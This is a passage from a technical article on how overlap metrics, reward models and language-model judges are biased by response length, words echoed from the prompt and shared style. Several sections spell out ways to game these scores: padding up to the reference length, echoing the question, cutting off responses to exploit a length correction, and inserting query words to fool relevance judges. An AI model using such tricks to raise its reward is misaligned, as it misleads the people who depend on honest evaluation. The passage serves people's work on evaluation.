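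A stable ranking can still be wrong. Casola and colleagues found that using more references raised the correlation with human ratings of individual summaries for systems from 2017 to 2019. For four recent language models, tested on 48 documents from 12 genres, more references either had no effect on the correlation or lowered it slightly. The raters mostly scored those models' summaries above the human references, and Stiennon and colleagues found ROUGE no better than chance in that situation.

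In translation, Zouhar and Bojar found that adding references improved sentence-level results up to about seven references and helped very little after that. The average τ across six metrics was 0.166 with all four original translations, compared with 0.154 with the best single translation. Giving some sentences a cheap reference and others an expensive one did not hurt any metric, so an evaluator on a budget can mix the two.

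Adding references helps less when their wording is similar. When Freitag and colleagues ranked systems with BLEU, they got a τ of 0.75 using two original translations and their two paraphrases, and 0.79 using a single paraphrase. Most n-grams that matched the paraphrases also matched the originals, so adding the paraphrases to the originals hardly changed the scores. Synthetic references may have the same problem. Casola and colleagues found that language models' summaries vary less than people's, so five references from five models may cover fewer wordings than five from people.

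Chang and colleagues found that agreement rose with the number of synthetic references, reaching 74.2% with five. But they added the writers in a fixed order, starting with Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, so the mix of writers changed along with the number. The best single writers already gave over 72%, so using five adds at most 2.2 points, or about 20 of the 889 pairs. That gain exceeds its margin of error only if BLEU with one reference and BLEU with five disagree on fewer than about 100 pairs. One good reference may be nearly as useful as five, and it is cheaper. For a pool of 50,000 training prompts, Claude's references cost $237, o4-mini's $92 and DeepSeek's $23.

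### How long they should be

Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the strongest models in the study, but its references gave only 69.5% agreement. They were 4.5 times as long as the responses, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Chang and colleagues found that agreement had a correlation of −0.78 with the difference in length between references and responses. They suggest that longer texts contain more unmatched n-grams, which obscure the useful signal.

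For BLEU, the brevity penalty provides a more specific explanation. Unmatched n-grams in the reference don't enter BLEU's precision at all, because its denominator counts only the response's n-grams. If two responses of lengths c₁ and c₂ are both shorter than a reference of length r, the ratio of their penalties is

$$\frac{\text{BP}_2}{\text{BP}_1}=\exp\left(r\left(\frac{1}{c_1}-\frac{1}{c_2}\right)\right)$$

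When one response has 200 words and another has 250, the shorter one needs more than 1.38 times the precision of the longer one to win against a 320-word reference, and more than 2.46 times against a 900-word reference. As the reference grows, BLEU's choices therefore approach those of the length baseline. Gemini's 69.5% lies between that baseline and the result for Claude, as would be expected under this explanation.

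ROUGE has a similar problem. With m matching words, ROUGE-1 F1 equals 2m/(c + r). When r is much larger than c, the denominator is nearly the same for both responses, so the one with more matching words scores higher even if it also contains a lot of padding.

The −0.78 is weaker evidence than it looks. If it is a correlation across the nine reference models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.95 to −0.24. The models also differ in style and accuracy. Having one model answer every prompt at several lengths would separate the effect of length from the other two. Until someone does that, it is sensible to ask the reference writer for answers about as long as the responses, and to check the ratio of their lengths before computing any scores.

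### Results when training on different references

Chang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on BLEU with references from different sources. Each run used the 1,000 prompts on which the untrained model scored lowest. The Tulu3 references came with the public dataset that supplied the prompts. People wrote 45% of the references in the wider pool of 50,000, and models such as ChatGPT wrote the rest. In each of the four benchmarks, another language model grades the answers to a set of questions, here on a scale of 0 to 100.

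| Source of references | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard v1 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3 | 73.0 | 30.9 | 13.3 | 64.0 | 45.3 |
| Five sources together | 71.9 | 28.2 | 11.9 | 64.9 | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 72.5 | 25.1 | 11.6 | 62.6 | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70.4 | 24.8 | 10.7 | 63.8 | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.7 | 23.9 | 11.9 | 63.2 | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.4 | 19.1 | 9.7 | 64.7 | 41.2 |
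| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.3 | 10.1 | 6.3 | 61.8 | 34.6 |
| No training | 63.5 | 16.2 | 5.6 | 51.8 | 34.3 |

Training on Gemini's references barely improved the average score. Scores rose by 10 points on WildBench but fell on MT-Bench and the first version of Arena-Hard.

A limit on response length probably contributed. During training, the policy could write at most 512 tokens, while Gemini's references averaged 670. Claude's averaged 300, and o4-mini's and DeepSeek's averaged 400. The Tulu3 references had been filtered to at most 512. With a 670-token reference, the brevity penalty multiplies the reward by 0.73 for a 512-token response and by 0.20 for a 256-token one. The policy could more than triple its reward by going from 256 tokens to the limit, even if precision didn't improve. A model that learns to write until it is cut off may get little practice in finishing an answer. With a 300-token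 reference, the brevity penalty gives no incentive to write more than 300 tokens.

This explanation fits the result for the five sources together, which included Gemini and still averaged 44.2. BLEU bases its length penalty on the reference closest in length to the output, so the other four sources would usually have kept the policy from being penalized for writing less than Gemini. The explanation doesn't account for why WildBench scores rose so much. Training again with a higher limit, or with Gemini references of about 300 tokens, would test it directly.

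The averages for the remaining single synthetic sources span 1.7 points. Using 5,000 prompts instead of 1,000 changed the average by 0.7 points with the Tulu3 references and by 1.8 points when training on a reward model, so a 1.7-point gap between two sources could easily be noise. Llama-3.1-8B is far smaller than Claude, yet its references produced nearly the same result.

Measuring agreement with human votes takes much less compute than a training run. It can rule out a terrible reference writer, but there is no good evidence that it can show which of several decent ones is best for training. Chang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.34 between agreement and training results across the five synthetic sources and call it moderately strong, but five points are too few to support that. The 95% range runs from about −0.77 to 0.94, which includes a strong relationship in either direction.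 Gemini's result is also so far below the others that it must have a large influence on the correlation. In addition, the agreement study lists Llama-3-8B and the training study lists Llama-3.1-8B, so one of the five points may combine two different models.

### When the reference writer and the judge share a style

A single judge, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, produced all the benchmark scores in the table. The best single synthetic source was o4-mini, also from OpenAI, and answers from GPT-4 make up over a quarter of the Tulu3 pool. If the judge is biased toward the style of other OpenAI models, a policy trained to match that style will score higher without giving better answers.

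In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of bias. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a smaller "student" model to imitate each set of answers. The three large models, the "teachers", then judged the students against one another. The preference leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under the two teachers being compared. If each student wins 60% of the time under its own teacher and 40% under the other, the average is 50% and the score is 20%.

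| Teachers and judges | Student: Mistral-7B | Student: Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The bias was large in both pairs that included Gemini and close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Those two may judge each other's student models fairly, or they may share biases that Gemini lacks, in which case replacing one with the other would not make the judging independent. The bias grew with the share of synthetic text in the training data and was largest for the smallest students in each model family. Li and colleagues suggest that small models learn mainly repeated surface features such as format.

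These students learned by imitation, so the percentages don't apply to models trained with BLEU, though the mechanism plausibly does, since BLEU directly rewards the reference writer's wording. Shared style is only one possible reason for the order in Chang and colleagues' table, because the Tulu3 references were also partly human-written and short enough for the policy to match in length.

Giving the judge a trusted reference answer may not solve the problem. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested language-model judges on question answering with deliberately swapped references and found that the judges often failed to follow a reference that conflicted with what they had learned in training. BLEU, by contrast, gives credit for matching the reference even when the reference is wrong. A safer comparison of reference sources would use judges from several model families and have people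 rate a sample of the same outputs.

The agreement rates from Chatbot Arena don't depend on an automatic judge, because people cast the votes, but shared style can inflate them too. BLEU tends to favour a response from a model related to the one that wrote the reference. If that model is also the stronger of the two being compared, BLEU will agree with the voters partly because of shared style, not because it measures quality. An evaluator can check for this by dropping every pair in which a response and the reference come from the same developer and recomputing the agreement rate.

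## Separating the effect of response length

People and many reward models favour longer responses, so much of a score's agreement with their preferences may come from length, even if the score beats the length baseline. The size of this effect depends partly on how the score's formula treats extra words.

### How length enters the formulas

Adding words to a response can raise its ROUGE recall but never lower it. Recall is the number of matches divided by the length of the reference, which stays fixed, and added words can't remove matches. For example, a response that listed every word in the dictionary several times would have a ROUGE-1 recall close to 1.

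F1 charges for extra words, but not much. For ROUGE-1 it is 2m/(c + r), with m matching words, c words in the response and r in the reference. If someone adds k words and a share q of them match, the score rises whenever

$$\frac{2(m+qk)}{c+k+r}>\frac{2m}{c+r}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q>\frac{F_1}{2}$$

Adding words to a response with an F1 of 0.3 therefore raises its score if more than 15% of the added words match the reference. Words like "the" and "of" can often provide enough matches, until clipping stops further repeats from counting. The same rule holds for ROUGE-L if m is replaced by the length of the longest common subsequence, but the new matches must also be in the same order as in the reference.

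BLEU's precision tends to fall as a response grows, because every added n-gram goes into the denominator and many of them match nothing. The brevity penalty works in the other direction, but it punishes only texts shorter than the reference. Below that length it more than makes up for the lost precision. If the added words match nothing at all, each precision shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/c, so

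$$\text{BLEU}\;\propto\;\frac{1}{c}\,e^{\,1-r/c}\qquad (c\le r)$$

which keeps increasing until c = r. Adding 100 words of nonsense to a 100-word response raises its BLEU against a 200-word reference by about 35%. Another 200 words of nonsense would then halve the score. BLEU thus rewards padding up to the length of the reference and punishes it afterwards, while ROUGE recall never punishes it.

### Cutting and repeating real answers

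In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) measured the effect of length on the scores of real answers. Their system wrote paragraph-length answers to questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and they used ROUGE-L to compare these with Reddit users' answers. They cut every answer to a fixed fraction of its length. As a control, they repeated the cut text until it was as long as the original.

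| Share kept | Average tokens kept | ROUGE-L, cut | ROUGE-L, cut and repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 17.4 | 18.2 |
| 20% | 37 | 20.8 | 21.1 |
| 30% | 56 | 22.2 | 22.4 |
| 50% | 93 | 23.4 | 23.6 |
| 80% | 149 | 24.2 | 24.3 |
| 100% | 187 | 24.4 | 24.4 |

Cutting the answers to a tenth of their length lowered scores by 7 points, and repetition restored only 0.8 of those points, so extra length helps little if it only repeats text. The gains also shrink quickly as answers get longer. The second tenth of an answer added 3.4 points, while the last fifth added 0.2.

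The control rules out repetition but not other kinds of padding. A new sentence that adds no information still contains new words, and some of them will match the reference. An answer to an unrelated question, taken at random from the training data, scored 16.2, not far below the 17.4 for the first tenth of an answer on the right topic.

Length may also explain most of the system's lead on the public leaderboard, where it scored 23.2 and BART scored 20.6. The system's answers averaged 187 words, while answers from a public demonstration of a similar BART model averaged 59. Cutting the system's answers to about 56 tokens lowered its score by 2.2 points, nearly the whole lead. When Krishna and colleagues retrained their model for a dialogue task with one-sentence replies, it scored below the BART baselines. The system's higher ROUGE-L didn't reflect readers' preferences either. The longest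 human answer to each question scored only 21.2 on average, but people preferred it to the system's answer 68% of the time. They preferred the system's answer 14% of the time, and the remaining 18% were ties.

### Agreement that comes from length alone

Chang and colleagues tested the two parts of BLEU separately on Chatbot Arena pairs and found that neither n-gram precision nor the brevity penalty alone reached high agreement with human preference. One would expect this from the formulas. Precision alone favours short, safe responses, while voters lean towards long ones. The brevity penalty alone gives the same ranking as the length baseline, except that two responses tie when both are longer than the reference.

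The result shows that BLEU does more than favor longer responses, but not that it does well when people prefer the shorter one. The length baseline agreed with 65.1% of votes and BLEU with 74.2%, and very different scorers could produce those totals. The hypothetical example below assumes that people chose the longer response in 65.1% of pairs and that no pair has responses of equal length.

| Hypothetical scorer | Agreement where the longer response won | Agreement where the shorter response won | Overall agreement | How often it picks the longer response |
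|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74.2% | 74.2% | 74.2% | 57.3% |
| B | 90.0% | 44.7% | 74.2% | 77.9% |
| Length baseline | 100% | 0% | 65.1% | 100% |

The overall rate is 0.651 times the first column plus 0.349 times the second, and it is the same for A and B. But B does worse than chance when people prefer the shorter response, so using it as a training reward would mostly teach a model to write longer responses.

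The simplest remedy is to report both groups. In a sample of 889 pairs, the smaller group would have about 310, for a margin of error of 5 to 6 points, easily enough to tell A from B. An evaluator who wants one number can average the two groups with equal weight. The length baseline then gets exactly 50%, B gets 67.4% and A still gets 74.2%. A reader can even recover the split from a published study that gives the overall agreement A, the share of pairs L in which the longer response won and the share P in which the scorer picked the longer one:

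$$\text{agreement where the longer response won}=\frac{A+P-(1-L)}{2L}$$

Real scorers differ widely in how much their accuracy depends on response length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) reports the accuracy of several reward models on RewardBench, separating pairs where the better response was longer from pairs where it was shorter. FsfairX was right on 95.1% of the first group and 77.9% of the second. GRM, a smaller model, was right on 89.9% and 89.3%. The two models' overall accuracies differed by only 2.3 points.

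Another remedy is to match on length, for example by keeping only pairs whose lengths differ by less than 10%. A preference for longer responses can then have very little effect on the result. Matching is easy to explain, but it discards most of the data, and the result may not hold for pairs in which one response is three times as long as the other.

Logistic regression keeps all the pairs. The evaluator predicts each vote from the difference in the metric's scores and the difference in length together:

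$$P(\text{first response preferred})=\text{logistic}\big(\beta\,\Delta\text{score}+\phi\,\Delta\text{length}\big),\qquad \text{logistic}(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

If β is clearly positive without the length term and drops to about zero with it, the score was contributing nothing beyond length.

### Length-controlled win rates

The best-known use of this regression corrects a language-model judge instead of an overlap score. AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses with those of a baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate is the average probability that the judge gives to the model's response being better. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if the two responses had the same length. For model m, baseline b and instruction x, with responses z, they fitted

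$$P(m\text{ wins})=\text{logistic}\Big(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}(\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b))}\Big)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\Big)$$

The θ terms stand for the general quality of the two models. The γ term is the difficulty of the instruction, and the ψ terms let difficulty affect the models differently. The middle term is the effect of length. It divides the difference by its standard deviation, and the tanh function flattens it out, so that going from slightly longer to much longer matters less and less. The corrected win rate sets the length term to zero and averages over the instructions:

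$$\text{win rate}^{LC}=100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{logistic}\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline, its φ is 1, and its responses are always one standard deviation longer. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, its raw win rate is logistic(0.76), or 68%. Its corrected win rate is 50%.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling models to answer as concisely or in as much detail as possible. Ideally, these instructions would not change a model's score much.

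| Model | Win rate, concise | Win rate, verbose | Length-controlled, concise | Length-controlled, verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 12.8% | 15.8% | 22.0% |

The correction works very well for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral, but less well for the other models. The gap between concise and verbose prompts only narrowed from 15.2 to 12.1 points for Claude 2.1, and it grew from 5.4 to 6.2 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The correction also raises the scores, so the improvement is clearer in relative terms. The normalised standard deviation across the concise, verbose and ordinary prompts fell from 25% to 10%. Some of the remaining gap may be fair, because a model told to be brief leaves things out.

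Removing the effect of length raised the judge's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models. The p-value for that increase was 0.07, so it could be chance. If the increase is real, the judge's bias toward long answers was stronger than that of Arena visitors, who also like them. Otherwise, removing the effect of length would not have brought the two rankings closer.

A length correction gives developers a new way to cheat, by cutting off the model's responses to questions it handles badly. Short responses and losses would then coincide perfectly, so the regression would attribute the losses to length and the correction would remove their effect on the score. Dubois and colleagues therefore added a weak penalty on large values of the length coefficient φ, which makes the regression attribute losses to the model first and only the unexplained remainder to length.

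A correction of this kind also has to extrapolate when a model's responses are almost always longer than the baseline's. Few of the paired responses have similar lengths, so the corrected win rate depends heavily on the assumed tanh curve.

### Length in preference training

Researchers first measured the problem systematically in reward models. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models on three kinds of preference data using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that predates GRPO. They grouped responses by length in 20-token ranges and compared the average rewards before and after training within each range, so that longer responses couldn't account for an increase.

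On WebGPT's questions, only 2% of the increase in reward occurred within the groups, compared with 27% for general dialogue and 53% for technical questions from Stack Exchange. The 2% is less certain than it looks, because average length on WebGPT rose from 100 to 230 tokens and few groups contained many responses from both before and after training. The share was 15% for a variant that kept the model closer to its starting point, where response lengths before and after training overlapped more.

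They then replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

$$R^*(y)=1-\left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L}-1\right|$$

where L is a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. The table shows how often simulated human judges, which were language models, preferred each method's responses to those of the starting model.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
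| Training on a reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight responses from the starting model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

A reward based only on length did about as well as a trained reward model. The judges' preference for longer responses can't fully explain this, because on WebGPT the model trained on length did better than the longest-of-eight method even though its responses were shorter (118 tokens against 141). Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving far from the starting model ruled out repetitive text, which pushed the model to be more descriptive. Without that penalty, the win rates on WebGPT and dialogue fell to 53% and 51%.

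The models were small by current standards and the reward models were weak, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to newer systems. The length-only control is still worth copying. If a model improves when trained on BLEU, a second run rewarded only for approaching the average reference length would show how much of the improvement depended on BLEU.

Singhal and colleagues also tried to remove the length bias by balancing the preference data so that longer and shorter responses won equally often. The WebGPT reward model's correlation with length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance, which suggests that it had mostly learned to favor length. On the dialogue data, balancing lowered accuracy from 80% to 73.1%, and the correlation with length was still 0.62. A form of data augmentation did better, roughly halving the correlation on WebGPT while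 slightly raising accuracy.

### Changing length on purpose

Comparing existing responses can't fully separate the effect of length from the effects of other features that vary with it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore had a language model rewrite responses to be more verbose, then rewrite the verbose versions back to normal length. Both texts in each pair were thus model rewrites and differed as little as possible apart from length. They gave 100 of these pairs to four reward models and three language-model judges, and collected three human votes per pair.

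The models chose the verbose version 60.1% of the time. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is nearly 10 points, so this is barely distinguishable from no preference. Comparing the models with people is more informative than the rate itself, because a model that chooses verbose text as often as people do isn't biased relative to them. Length and vagueness were the two features on which the language-model judges differed most from people.

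Even here, length wasn't the only thing that changed. In one of the paper's examples, the short response says that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The verbose version adds jogging and cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day and the hormone cortisol. Much of that is padding, but some of it is information, so a reader who preferred the verbose version wouldn't necessarily be mistaken. Krishna and colleagues' repetition added words but no information.

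Bharadwaj and colleagues then fine-tuned reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected response was made worse in one of these ways. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length.

### Correcting a score after the fact

Retraining a reward model takes substantial resources, so Shinoda and colleagues compared three corrections that don't require it. A length penalty subtracts 0.001 points from the reward per character. The second correction uses locally weighted regression to estimate the typical reward for each length, then subtracts it, leaving the part that length doesn't predict. Their own method finds neurons inside the reward model whose activity tracks length or one of four other surface features, including overlap with the prompt, and fixes each neuron's activity at its median value.

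They tested all three on RM-Bench, a benchmark of response pairs in which the better response is known. The better response has the more elaborate style in the easy split, while the worse response has it in the hard split.

| Reward model and correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| with length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
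| with locally weighted regression | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| with neuron-level correction | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 71.2 |
| GRM | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 | 68.0 |
| with length penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 | 68.9 |
| with locally weighted regression | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| with neuron-level correction | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 | 68.6 |

Locally weighted regression raised FsfairX's score on the hard split from 49.8 to 80.1 but lowered its score on the easy split from 88.4 to 59.6, leaving the average unchanged. The correction had replaced a bias towards elaborate responses with a bias towards plain ones. For GRM, the same method made the easy and hard scores nearly equal, as a successful correction should, and raised the average by about a point. The same setting can therefore be right for one reward model and far too strong for another.

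Shinoda and colleagues present their neuron-level method as a way to avoid this trade-off. On RM-Bench, the method mostly avoids the trade-off by changing very little. FsfairX still gets only 49% of the hard pairs right, slightly worse than before.

The trade-off is not inevitable, however. On RewardBench, locally weighted regression raised FsfairX's accuracy from 77.9% to 86.0% when the better response was shorter and lowered it by only 1.7 points when the better response was longer.

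The corrections also affected models trained on the corrected preferences. Shinoda and colleagues used FsfairX to pick the best and worst of five responses to each of 60,000 prompts, then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the choices. Adding the length penalty made the trained model's responses about a fifth shorter. It also raised the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 37.8% to 44.0% and lowered its ordinary win rate from 49.7% to 46.9%. Shinoda and colleagues suspect that the method penalized long responses too heavily. But the ordinary win rate comes from a judge biased toward longer responses, so it would probably fall even if the shorter responses were just as good. People would have to compare the outputs to determine which model is better, because the two win rates aren't enough.

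### When length carries content

A longer response is sometimes better because it is more complete, and all of these corrections may remove some of the credit for that completeness. In the bridge example from the first section, "the bridge opened in 1932" is shorter than the reference because it leaves out the number of lanes, so a scorer is right to prefer the longer, complete answer. In the regression that Dubois and colleagues use, if a model's longer responses win because they answer more of the question, φ absorbs part of that advantage and the corrected win rate excludes it.

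Even the experts in Xu and colleagues' study, who read slowly and had to explain their choices, usually chose the longer answer. Padding is less likely to impress such readers, so the longer answers probably contained more of what they wanted.

Length can also help to predict preferences when the average difference is tiny. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) studied HH-RLHF, a public set of preference pairs from Anthropic. The preferred responses averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, a difference of about three words. Yet giving a reward model the length as an explicit input raised its accuracy from 72% to 75%. A small average difference can hide larger differences in opposite directions between individual pairs. For example, a short refusal may be better for a dangerous request and a full explanation for an ordinary one. The reward model can learn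 such patterns because it lets the effect of length depend on the text. Its higher accuracy doesn't show that people were right to choose the responses they did.

Length is a fault when the extra words add nothing or when the user asked for a short answer. An evaluator can test the first case by taking a sample of pairs in which the longer response won, having an editor cut everything redundant from that response, and asking new readers to compare the trimmed version with the other response. If the trimmed version still wins, the original readers wanted its content, and agreeing with them should count in the scorer's favor. If it now loses, they were responding to the length.

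## Separating the effect of words repeated from the prompt

Because a good reference often reuses words from the question, a response can match it by repeating the question, without answering it. The echo ratio measures how much of a response consists of such words:

$$\text{echo ratio}=\frac{\text{words in the response that also occur in the prompt}}{\text{words in the response}}$$

Shinoda and colleagues use the example prompt "why do leaves change color in autumn". The response "leaves change color in autumn because chlorophyll breaks down" has nine words, five of them from the prompt, so its echo ratio is 5/9. The response "Chlorophyll breaks down and other pigments become visible" has an echo ratio of 0. Both answer the question, so the ratio alone doesn't measure quality.

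Suppose the reference is "leaves change color in autumn because trees stop making chlorophyll". The response that restates the question gets a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.737, compared with 0.111 for the one that doesn't. The question alone gets 0.588. Adding "leaves change color in autumn because" to the start of the low-scoring answer raises its score to 0.583, although the person who asked learns nothing from those words.

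Repeating words from the prompt raises the score most when the reference is short. A 12-word question can't match much of a 300-word reference, and even if a response repeated the question five times, BLEU's brevity penalty would multiply its score by exp(1 − 300/60), or about 0.018. The effect can also be large when the prompt contains a text to revise. If a user asks for a paragraph with its spelling corrected, returning the paragraph unchanged may match nearly every word of the reference.

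### Copied questions and unrelated answers

Krishna and colleagues tested two kinds of output that don't answer their Reddit questions. The first was the question itself, repeated five times because longer outputs tend to get higher ROUGE-L. The second was an answer to a random question from the training data. They compared both with RAG and BART + DPR, two trained systems that look up Wikipedia passages before answering.

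| Output | ROUGE-L, validation | ROUGE-L, test | Unigram F1, validation | Unigram F1, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question copied five times | 20.0 | 16.9 | 16.6 | 14.8 |
| Answer to a random question | 16.2 | 15.5 | 17.8 | 17.1 |
| RAG | 16.1 | 14.1 | 17.2 | 14.5 |
| BART + DPR | 18.5 | 17.4 | 18.8 | 17.9 |
| Longest answer to the most similar training question | 20.7 | 18.7 | 25.2 | 21.6 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 | 23.2 | 25.6 | 22.9 |
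| Longest human answer | 21.2 | – | 26.7 | – |

On ROUGE-L, the copied question beat RAG on both the validation and test sets. It also beat BART + DPR on the validation set but lost to it by half a point on the test set. The unrelated answer beat RAG clearly on the test set but by only 0.1 on the validation set. Both scored well below the strongest system. The comparison with people is worse for ROUGE-L, because only 1.2 points separate a question repeated five times from a real human answer.

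The copied question ranked lower on unigram F1, coming last on the validation set and next to last on the test set. The two scores can't be based on the same word counts, because the copied question gets 20.0 on ROUGE-L F1 and 16.6 on unigram F1. A longest common subsequence never contains more words than the two texts share, so ROUGE-L F1 could not exceed unigram F1 if both used identical words. The programs must split or weight the text differently, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

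The two baselines expose different weaknesses. The copied question contains the topic's names and nouns but no answer, while the unrelated answer has the forum's style and common words but the wrong topic. For one question about shielding electronics, an unrelated answer about "fast lanes" and "slow lanes" got a ROUGE-L of 19.4, while a human answer about the metal container got 18.6. The scoring rule also raises the baselines' scores. Each question had about 12 human answers and the program kept the best match, so an output that doesn't answer the question has about a dozen chances to overlap with a reference.

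Common words such as "the" and "in" inflate any overlap with the prompt, so Krishna and colleagues also measured overlap using only nouns, names and numbers. In their system's answers, 13.4% of these words came from the question, compared with 8.3% in human answers. The extra repetition may account for some of the system's lead in ROUGE-L, but these two percentages are not enough to tell how much.

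### Whether reward models have the same weakness

A reward model reads the prompt, so it could learn to treat words repeated from it as a sign of relevance. Shinoda and colleagues tested for this on RewardBench by splitting the pairs into those where the better response had the higher echo ratio and those where it had the lower one. Their published percentages are consistent with groups of 346 and 257 pairs, and the margins in the table assume those sizes. INF, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, is far larger than GRM and FsfairX.

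| Reward model | Accuracy, better response echoes more | Accuracy, better response echoes less | Gap | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 92.2% | 89.9% | +2.3 | ±4.6 |
| FsfairX | 79.5% | 82.5% | −3.0 | ±6.3 |
| INF | 97.4% | 95.7% | +1.7 | ±3.0 |
| FsfairX with length penalty | 86.7% | 86.0% | +0.7 | ±5.6 |
| FsfairX with locally weighted regression | 87.6% | 86.4% | +1.2 | ±5.4 |

The gaps are small, go in different directions, and are all within their margins. For comparison, FsfairX's accuracy differed by 17 points depending on whether the better response was longer.

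Response length may explain FsfairX's negative gap. The same restatement takes up a larger share of a short response than of a long one, so responses with high echo ratios tend to be short. FsfairX is biased against short responses. When Shinoda and colleagues corrected for length, accuracy rose about twice as much in the group where the better response echoed more as in the other group, and the gap became positive.

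A weak preference for echoing does show up in a much larger sample. Each of the three reward models picked 60,000 pairs of best and worst responses for training. The best response had the higher echo ratio in 54.6% to 56.0% of pairs, depending on the model. That is too consistent to be chance, but it needn't be a bias, because a response that stays on the subject will reuse some of the prompt's words.

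Training on those choices hardly changed how much a model echoed the prompt. The average echo ratio for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 was 0.27 before training and 0.27 to 0.29 afterwards, while its responses grew from about 1,320 characters to between 1,540 and 1,670. If only one of these biases can be fixed, length is the better choice.

Oprea and Bâra found a similar pattern in the human preferences in HH-RLHF. They measured how similar each response was to its prompt in meaning, using numerical representations from a small language model instead of shared words. The similarities of preferred and rejected responses had nearly identical distributions, both peaking between about 0.75 and 0.85, so favoring high similarity alone would predict very little. Even so, giving a reward model the similarity as an extra input raised its accuracy from 72% to 77%, a larger gain than length had provided.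 Similarity to the prompt apparently helps only in combination with what the response says.

*Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (2022) examined learned scores that rate summaries and dialogue without a reference text. Word overlap, length and perplexity (how predictable a text is to a language model) correlated with human judgement about as well as the learned scores did. The learned scores also correlated fairly strongly with those simple features, so they may have been measuring little else.

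### Relevance judges and query words

A similar problem arises in search, where developers now use language models to judge whether a passage is relevant to a query. An irrelevant passage can contain every word of the query. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge 4,222 passages that people at NIST had already rated.

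The human judges considered 33% of the passages relevant. With the simplest instructions, GPT-4o accepted 32%, GPT-4 53% and Cohere's Command-R+ 84%. Alaofi and colleagues found that the passages GPT-4o wrongly accepted contained 81% of the query's words on average, compared with 74% for those it rightly accepted and 71% for those it rightly rejected. For all nine models, wrongly accepted passages contained more of the query's words than rightly accepted ones, with differences ranging from one percentage point for Claude-3 Haiku and Command-R to seven for GPT-4o.

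These averages alone don't prove that the words misled the judges. The few mistakes a good judge makes will be on passages that look relevant for any number of reasons. Alaofi and colleagues therefore inserted query words into random and irrelevant passages, and report that this strongly influenced the models' labels. *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) repeated this kind of test on two judges and found their vulnerability generally low or negligible. The weakness evidently depends on the model and the prompt, so anyone using a language model as a judge has to test that particular judge.

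### How much current models repeat

Much of Gemma-2's echo ratio of 0.27 must come from common words like "the" and "is". Comparing each response with a randomly chosen other prompt gives the overlap to expect from common words alone. Subtracting this leaves the overlap specific to the response's own prompt.

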